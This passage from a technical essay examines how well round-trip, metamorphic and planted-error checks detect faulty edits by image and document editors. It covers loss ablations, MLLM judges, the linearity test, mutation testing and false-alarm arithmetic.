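| Attention term added | 0.062 | 0.932 | 0.296 |

They write that the version with only the direction and return terms tends to stay too close to the source, and that adding the similarity term lets it edit more freely. The figures don't clearly support this. Each added term brought the output closer to the reference but slightly lowered its match with the caption. Many of the reference edits are probably local, so a reference mostly looks like its source. An editor that changes less can therefore do well on the first two measures.

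CLIP is also used in both training and scoring, so some of the improvement is what the training aimed for. A study in which 50 participants compared six editors on 30 edits is better evidence. UIP2P ranked first both for following the instruction and for changing only the intended area.

Instead of CLIP, *Bootstrap Your Generator* (Tewel, Atzmon and colleagues, 2026) uses what an image generator has already learned. The generator makes a picture by removing noise in steps. It is trained to predict ε − *x* from a noisy picture (1 − *t*)*x* + *t*ε, where *x* is the clean picture, ε is random noise and *t* is the noise's share. The editor starts as a copy of the generator, but also receives a source picture and an instruction.

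The prior loss compares three predictions for the same noisy picture. The editor's prediction is *v*. The unmodified generator predicts *v*_s when given the source caption and *v*_e when given the edited one:

L_prior = 1 − cos(*v* − *v*_s, *v*_e − *v*_s) + α‖*v* − *v*_e‖².

If the captions are "three parrots under a canopy" and "three parrots in a forest", this term pushes the picture from canopy towards forest. The cycle-consistency loss has the editor G recover the source from the edited picture *y* with the inverse instruction *p*⁻¹, such as "remove the hat":

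L_cycle = ‖G((1 − *t*)*x* + *t*ε, *p*⁻¹, *y*) − (ε − *x*)‖².

Another identity loss has the same form but gives the editor *x* instead of *y*. Because the source has no hat to remove, this is a no-op test used for training, like the extra term in CycleGAN. The full loss is the sum of L_cycle, the weighted prior loss for both directions and the weighted identity loss.

Tewel and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn. A vision-language model scored the results out of 10.

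| Version | Edit success | Source preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Without cycle-consistency loss | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Without identity loss | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Without prior loss | 0.6 | 9.8 |

Without the prior loss, the editor learned to copy its input. Removing the cycle-consistency loss had a much smaller effect and even raised edit success. The round trip evidently makes this editor's changes more conservative, but other parts of the method also help preserve the source.

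The full method does well where before-and-after pairs are rare. Trained on about 330 videos, it won 75% of comparisons against Ditto, which was trained on a million video pairs, although the researchers first picked the best of four attempts by each method. It was poor at removing objects, scoring 1.9 against 6.9 for FLUX Kontext. Tewel and colleagues attribute this to the captions, because changing "a cat on a sofa" to "a sofa" doesn't make it explicit that the cat should be removed.

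*HorizonWeaver* (Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) combines the round trip with paired examples to edit driving scenes. The pairs directly penalise an editor that leaves the image unchanged. Each instruction also comes with a mask that marks where an object belongs and describes that object, for example as a white van. The backward edit has its own mask, so the editor has to guess less about what to put back.

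### Passing a test that was the training target

One of UIP2P's examples turns a person on a magazine cover into a cat, then back into a person. As with CycleGAN's maps, the return loss can fall further if the cat picture contains hidden traces of the original face.

The papers on UIP2P and *Bootstrap Your Generator* report no test for hidden signals. The formula for L_cycle gives some reason to expect less hiding than in CycleGAN. During the backward edit, the editor also receives a noisy copy of the source, and when *t* is small it can recover the source from that copy without using *y*. Training then does less to encourage hidden signals, but the loss is also a weaker check on the forward edit. When *t* is close to 1, the copy is almost pure noise and *y* is the main source of information, so training again encourages hiding. The method also supplies *y* as a clean image, so nothing wipes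 out a faint signal in it.

The magazine cover suggests a test. If the intermediate picture shows only a cat and the editor still returns recognisably the same face, the face must have survived in a form that viewers can't see. A face-recognition program could measure how closely the returned face matches the original, both when the editor is given the untouched cat picture and when it is given a degraded copy.

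Training an editor on the round trip makes a pass less informative, even without hidden signals. Without that training, a good return is some evidence of a faithful edit, because lost or replaced content usually makes the return worse. Training rewards the good return directly, so the return can improve while the forward edit stays the same or gets weaker, as happened in the version of *Bootstrap Your Generator* that copied its input. A bad return is still informative if the edit was reversible, because the editor failed at something it was trained to do. To give a pass much weight, the tester needs evidence that the training did not reward, such as a backward edit by a separately trained system.

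### What the image measures overlook

The usual measures can give conflicting results about which picture is better. On PasteBench, a correction method called FreqEdit had slightly higher pixel accuracy than the unmodified FLUX.2 klein (14.7 decibels against 13.7) but a clearly worse LPIPS distance (0.74 against 0.61). FreqEdit also kept more of the pasted objects than any other method.

Pixel measures penalise a picture that has shifted by a pixel or two, even if it shows the same scene. LPIPS is closer to human perception, but it also averages over the whole picture, so it can miss a small object. A CLIP caption score doesn't use the source picture, so for the caption "a woman in a red hat", a different woman in a red hat can score as well as the right one.

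Liu, Weingord and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation* that such measures can give high scores to edits that people dislike and low scores to edits that people accept. They propose replacing the single score with twelve questions, which people or a vision-language model answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average answers to five of the questions.

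| Question | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did the other parts of the picture stay the same? | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Did people, animals and objects keep their identity? | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Does the edit match the instruction? | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Does the texture match the surroundings? | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Do the edges of the edit look natural? | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Liu, Weingord and colleagues describe the model's scores as closely aligned with people's. That is fair for texture and edges, but the model scored unchanged areas and identity higher than people did by about a point or more, and those two questions matter most for content substitution. For edits that changed the number of objects, the model's identity score was 6.4, compared with 4.2 from people. Close averages can also hide disagreements about individual pictures.

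Of the twelve questions, the one about unchanged areas got the lowest average score from both people and the model, but the model scored it higher than people did. The preservation scores for *Bootstrap Your Generator* also come from a vision-language model, so its 7.6 out of 10 may be too high as well.

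## What the checks caught, what they missed and what a pass is worth

The eight cases range from compilers to photo editors, and no relation worked well in all of them.

| System | Relation | What it caught | What passed unseen | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers, databases and language models | Equivalent programs, queries that add up, reworded inputs | Hundreds of bugs, and about a quarter of language models' wrong answers | Errors that both runs shared | Rounding, and inputs altered too much or too little |
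| Translators and code models | Round trip, changing one word | Differences between systems, averaged over many texts | Untranslated words, literal idioms | Errors in the backward step |
| CycleGAN | Round trip, used as a training loss | Little, until testers added noise | Content carried by a faint signal | Real detail destroyed by the noise |
| Scan translators | Round trip, plus a separate tumour detector | The detector exposed tumours added or removed | Tumours swapped and swapped back | Detector errors |
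| Photo enlargers | Shrinking the result, flipping the input | Contradictions with the small picture | A different person's face | Text and digits, which lack the symmetry |
| Portrait editors and image generators | Preservation, equivalent prompts | Changed skin tone, age or gender, and missing objects | Changed eyes or identity, and omissions in both pictures | Lighting, and random variation between runs |
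| Document editors | Chains of round trips | Lost entries and wrong amounts | Entries in the wrong file, half-finished edits | Errors in the backward edit or its record file |
| Image editors | Round trips, requests for no change | Drift across the whole picture | Small replaced objects | Redrawn texture, and content the editor had to guess |

The relations worked best on compilers and databases, where most comparisons are exact. The round-trip check was least effective on models already trained to minimise round-trip error.

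### How errors get past a check

Nearly every check ends by comparing two results, and an error passes if the two are still close enough. In these cases that happened in six ways:

- **Hidden information:** the intermediate result contains the original in a form that the user doesn't see.
- **No change:** the editor skips all or part of the edit, which leaves little to undo.
- **Consistent swaps:** the editor exchanges two things and later exchanges them back, or makes the same exchange in both runs.
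- **Unmeasured content:** the parser or detector doesn't cover the part that changed.
- **Shared bias:** both runs favour the same wrong result.
- **A blind similarity function:** the comparison covers the changed part, but the score barely moves.

A tester may not notice that a metric ignores part of a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* also tried BERTScore on the returned documents. BERTScore uses at most the first 512 tokens, so it compared only the opening of most documents, and an invented entry near the end of one of these could not affect the score. Among returned documents of roughly the right length, BERTScore's rank correlation with the parsers' scores was only 0.28.

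More tests of the same kind will eventually expose a rare, random error, but they do little to expose these six. For some simpler programs, though, enough random tests of a single relation come close to a proof.

### The linearity test

In *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) studied how to test and even correct a program without a list of right answers. Their best-known test, usually called the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test, is for linear functions.

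Suppose a program *f* takes a string of *n* bits and returns one bit. Strings are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. The program is linear if *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) for every pair of strings. Equivalently, *f* returns 1 exactly when an odd number of positions in some fixed set hold a 1. There are 2ⁿ such sets, so there are 2ⁿ linear functions.

The test picks *x* and *y* at random, runs the program on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and checks the equation. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give the guarantee in this form:

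If Pr[*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*)] ≥ 1 − ε, then some linear function agrees with *f* on at least a 1 − ε fraction of all strings.

For example, suppose two programs are meant to report whether a three-bit string contains an odd number of 1s. Program A gets one string wrong, and Program B ignores the last bit.

| String | Correct answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
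| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Program A fails on 18 of the 64 possible pairs. For example, it returns 0 for 110 and 1 for 001, but 0 for their sum, 111. Program B passes on all 64 pairs but is wrong on half of the strings, because it computes the wrong linear function.

The proof of the guarantee is short. For each linear function *L*, let *a*_L be the share of strings on which *f* agrees with *L* minus the share on which it disagrees. O'Donnell and Tan show that the squares of these numbers always add up to 1, and that the probability of passing is ½ + ½ Σ *a*_L³. If that probability is at least 1 − ε, then

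1 − 2ε ≤ Σ *a*_L³ ≤ max *a*_L · Σ *a*_L² = max *a*_L.

So for at least one linear function, the fraction of strings on which *f* agrees with it exceeds the fraction on which *f* disagrees by at least 1 − 2ε, which means *f* disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of the strings.

A few known answers then determine which linear function it is. Here the answers for 100, 010 and 001 are enough, because every other string is a sum of these three strings. The check on 001 exposes Program B's error.

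A majority vote can correct rare errors. To find the right value for 111, we can compute *f*(*y*) + *f*(111 + *y*) for several random choices of *y* and take the most common result. With program A, six of the eight possible choices give the correct answer, so the vote will usually be right.

### What an editor lacks

*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) summarizes the theorem as showing that a global violation of linearity implies many local ones. Checking enough random pairs of inputs is therefore likely to expose a function that is far from linear. No comparable result is known for generative editors, which lack nearly everything the theorem relies on.

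Linearity is a very restrictive relation. Only eight of the 256 possible functions from three bits to one satisfy it everywhere. But any reversible change passes a round trip, including no change at all, and no short list of known answers would single out the intended one.

The theorem also needs inputs that can be added. Because *x*, *y* and *x* + *y* are each equally likely to be any string, the test covers all inputs evenly. Adding two photographs doesn't produce another ordinary photograph, and a tester's sample may look nothing like the pictures that users upload. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) describes extensions from bits to other finite groups and to numerical functions, but these still require inputs that can be added.

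Rounding weakens the guarantee even when every comparison is exact. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a function on a nine-hour clock, numbered 0 to 8. It rounds each hour to the nearest multiple of 3, so 8 becomes 9, which is 0 on this clock. The function fails the linearity test on only two ninths of random pairs, yet every linear function disagrees with it on at least two thirds of the inputs. Its failure rate is a third of its distance to the nearest linear function, whereas with bits the failure rate is never smaller than that distance. Editors also round, and the tester then adds a tolerance.

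Finally, *f* must return the same answer whenever it gets the same input. Many editors don't.

### Planting known errors

When no theorem gives a check's detection rate, the rate has to be measured. Software testers do this with mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, plant one small fault in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and calculate the share of copies that the tests reject, called the mutation score. The study of student-written relations for Java programs used this method.

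In *Metamorphic Coverage*, Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2025) use a faulty program to show how much the choice of relation matters. The program should return the absolute difference between two numbers, but it adds 1 when the first number isn't the larger one. It returns 2 for (2, 3) and 1 for (3, 2), so swapping the inputs exposes the fault. Adding 4 to both inputs doesn't expose it, because the program also returns 2 for (6, 7).

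The swap works because it sends the two runs through different lines of code. Ba and colleagues measured this difference by counting the lines that only one of the runs executed. For 50 of 64 bugs that metamorphic testing had found in databases, compilers and logic solvers, those lines overlapped with the later fix. The measure took 359 times less computing time than mutation testing. The time mutation testing takes may explain why only one of the ten well-known methods they reviewed had reported a mutation score. The measure can't be used on a neural editor, because every edit runs through much the same code.

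In the mutation tests reported in *Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms* (2018), metamorphic relations caught 81% of the planted faults in one program, and ordinary unit tests caught 33%. In a second program, the figures were 66% and 44%.

For an editor, it is easier to plant the errors in the output. With the price list, the procedure would be:

1. Convert the prices to dollars with a short script, so that the forward edit is certainly correct.
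2. Ask the editor for the backward edit and run the check. Any failure is a false alarm.
3. Change one dollar price in a copy of the correct list, for example from 80.00 to 30.00, and run the backward edit and the check again. A failure caused by that price is a detection.
4. Repeat both tests with many lists and many kinds of error.

For pictures, a 3D graphics program can supply the correct edits, as it did for the Blender rooms.

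The planted errors have to include consistent ones. In an order test, a wrong face planted in only one of the two pictures imitates a random slip, while the same wrong face planted in both imitates a bias, which the test will miss. If 30% of an editor's real errors are consistent and the check catches 90% of the others, it catches 63% of all errors, but a tester who planted only random slips would report 90%.

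Some planted changes are harmless, such as writing "$80" for "$80.00" in the price list. Software testers call these equivalent mutants, and a check that ignores one hasn't missed an error. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests language models that judge answers based on source documents, filters out such changes. A language model changes one value, such as a date, in every passage that mentions it, and a validation step then discards the example unless the change would alter a faithful answer.

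Planted errors can also leave traces that real ones don't, and vice versa. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) points out that editors which follow written instructions regenerate the whole picture, so a detector may react to the regeneration rather than the changed object. The paper includes a separate test to tell the two reactions apart. The safest comparison is to run the correct pictures through the same software as the altered ones.

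A good mutation score, the share of planted faults a check catches, doesn't guarantee that the check will catch real ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*. They report that the usual one-step code changes cannot produce some kinds of fault, including wrong hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before a program runs. The equivalent for editors would be planting only wrong digits and then trusting the check to catch misplaced entries.

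Small samples also leave a lot of room for error. If a check catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If 200 faithful edits produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.5%.

### What studies of planted errors have found

Most studies that plant errors in text or pictures test a judge, usually a language model that compares or rates results. They are relevant here because many checks use such a judge as their similarity function.

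For text, *BabelJudge* (2026) provides a ready-made set of errors. It cuts off the end of a text, shuffles sentences, changes numbers, removes names, or adds padding by repeating sentences. Padding makes a text longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. These changes depend only on spaces, digits, capitals and full stops, so the same program can apply them in many languages.

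*MAWILE* (2026) measures both kinds of mistake by recording how often a planted error moves the judge's verdict in the right direction and how often a rewording that keeps the meaning changes it. It also repeats the judgement on unaltered text, which gives the baseline that the study of equivalent picture prompts lacked.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) used metamorphic relations to find invented facts in answers. It beat an existing method, SelfCheckGPT, on four language models, by 0.14 to 0.43 in recall and by 0.04 to 0.11 in precision. The approach rests on the hypothesis that an invented answer will break the relations, which fails when a model invents the same answer every time.

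*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removes an essential part of something in a real photograph and tests whether a model reports it as missing. When asked directly, one open model with 8 billion parameters did so for 29.4% of the edited pictures. Instructions to inspect the picture carefully, step by step, raised this to 45.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated edited from original pictures much better than the model's answers did, which suggests that information about the missing part was at least partly available inside the model. But a generative editor had redrawn 64% of the edited pictures, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the redrawing.

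*EditInspector* (2025) compared models with people on a wider range of questions about edits and found that the leading models of the time assessed edits poorly. Today's models are much stronger, so their detection rates would have to be measured again.

Laban and colleagues reduced false alarms differently, by testing every pair of instructions before the main experiment. They ran each pair five times with each of two models and reviewed the pairs on which both models scored below 80. A language model sorted the failures into parser errors, faulty instructions and real editing errors. The team then repaired the parser or the instructions, or dropped the pair.

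### How many alarms are real

Suppose someone checks 1,000 edits, of which 2% are bad. The check detects 80% of bad edits and raises a false alarm on 10% of faithful ones. It flags 16 of the 20 bad edits and 98 of the 980 faithful ones, so only 16 of 114 alarms are real, or 14%. In general, if *b* is the share of bad edits, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

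Four of the 886 edits that pass are bad, so a pass lowers the chance that an edit is bad from 2% to about 0.45%.

With the detection and false-alarm rates of the more careful prompt in *MissingBench-Verified*, there would be about 9 real alarms and 74 false ones.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how good the editor is. If 20% of the edits were bad, the same check would give 160 real alarms and 80 false ones, so two thirds would be real. With a better editor, the share is lower even though the check is the same. This matters when reading published figures. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool behind the half a million tests on language models, reports false-positive rates of 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, measured as shares of the alarms rather than of the correct answers. Cho and colleagues used models that got more than a third of the original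 answers wrong, which is probably one reason why as many as 62% of the alarms they inspected were real.

A second check can help in two ways, depending on how the tester combines the results. The table applies when the second check has the same rates as the first and the two checks' errors are independent.

| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Bad edits among those that pass |
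|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 of 886 (0.45%) |
| Alarm only if both checks fail | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% | 7.2 of 977 (0.74%) |
| Alarm if either check fails | 19.2 | 186.2 | 9% | 0.8 of 795 (0.10%) |

Flagging an edit only when it fails both checks removes nine tenths of the false alarms but misses about three more bad edits. It also takes little extra work, because the second check only has to run on the 114 edits that failed the first. This suits a developer who wants a short list of faults to study. Someone about to sign a contract would do better with the last rule, even though it means rereading many sound passages.

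### When two checks share a blind spot

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose both checks use a similarity function that penalises redrawn grass, and this causes half of the 98 false alarms. Those 49 edits fail both checks, and two or three other good edits fail both by chance. That makes about 52 false alarms instead of 9.8, and only a fifth of all alarms are real.

Shared blind spots do harm when an edit must pass both checks to be accepted. Suppose four of the 20 bad edits are consistent swaps that neither check can detect, and both checks catch the other 16. Each check alone detects 80% of the bad edits, and so do the two together. About 0.5% of the edits that pass both checks are bad, so passing both is no better evidence than passing one, and the second check only adds false alarms.

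Two checks can miss the same errors even if they have no parts in common, because some errors are harder to catch. Suppose each check always catches ten of the 20 bad edits and has a 60% chance of catching each of the other ten, so it catches 80% on average. Then 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 bad edits get past both checks on average, twice the table's figure.

Software engineers encountered this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a classic experiment in which 24 of the versions had faults and failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of fault accounted for most of the joint failures. Later work found that using several versions could still be worthwhile.

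Programs written by language models show a similar pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared twelve models' solutions to 224 problems. Solutions from different models varied more than solutions from the same model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than chance would explain. Using another company's editor for the backward edit is therefore likely to help, though less than the table suggests.

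A check can also overlap with the editor's training. *UniRL-Zero* (2025) trains an image editor on round trips, such as adding and then removing a forest background, with a reward based on the CLIP similarity between the original and returned pictures. A round trip scored with CLIP would therefore not be an independent check on that editor.

Planted errors can show how much two checks overlap in what they miss. Suppose each check misses 20 of 100 planted errors. If the checks were independent, they would both miss about four of the same errors. If they both miss the same 15, the second check catches only five of the 20 errors the first missed, and the tester should look for one that fails for a different reason. For example, a round trip and a count of entries in the intermediate file make a better pair than two round trips with different wording.

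### Choosing a check

A no-op test is a reasonable first check for almost any editor. It is quick and shows how much damage the editor does when asked to change nothing. Which test to run next depends on the edit.

| Kind of edit | Suitable check | What to check separately |
|---|---|---|
| Converting, sorting or splitting a file | Round trip | Totals, counts and categories in the intermediate file |
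| Translating into a language the user can't read | Round trip with a different backward translator, changing one word | Idioms, names and numbers |
| Deleting, shortening or turning a picture grey | Preservation of what remains | Whether the right things disappeared |
| Adding, removing or recolouring one object | Comparison with the source outside the edited area | Shadows, and the object itself |
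| Changing the style or light of a whole picture | Preservation of faces, objects and lettering | Attributes that no detector covers |
| Making several unrelated changes | Both orders, with several runs of each | Unwanted changes that appear in either order |
| Enlarging or restoring a picture | Shrinking the result, flipping the input | Fine detail, against another photograph if one exists |

Round trips suit the first two rows because the original content should still be recoverable. For deletions, they mostly test how well the editor guesses what was removed. Adding an object is reversible in principle, but comparing the result with the source is more direct and avoids a second edit that could go wrong.

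For many edits, comparing the source with the output is simpler than checking any relation between several runs. If the user asked for one new date in a contract, a file-comparison program should list one changed line. Checking the price list is even simpler, because a spreadsheet can calculate the correct answers by multiplying the four prices by 1.25.

Pictures are harder to compare because regeneration slightly changes pixels everywhere. *What Changed?* (2025) uses a multimodal language model to find the differences between source and output and decide whether each one fits the instruction. It reports how many pictures contain a requested change, how much of the picture area has unrequested changes, and how many pictures show no visible change, which helps detect an editor that does nothing.

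Checking an edit this way requires the original photograph. In *Seeing the Edit*, no existing detector or model tested reached an AUC of 0.60 at recognising the paper's edits, where 0.50 is guessing. Anyone who keeps the original can also avoid much of the checking by pasting only the edited area into it. The rest of the picture is then unchanged, so only the pasted area and its edges need a closer look. This works for adding a hat, but less well for adding a lamp, because its light should affect the whole room.
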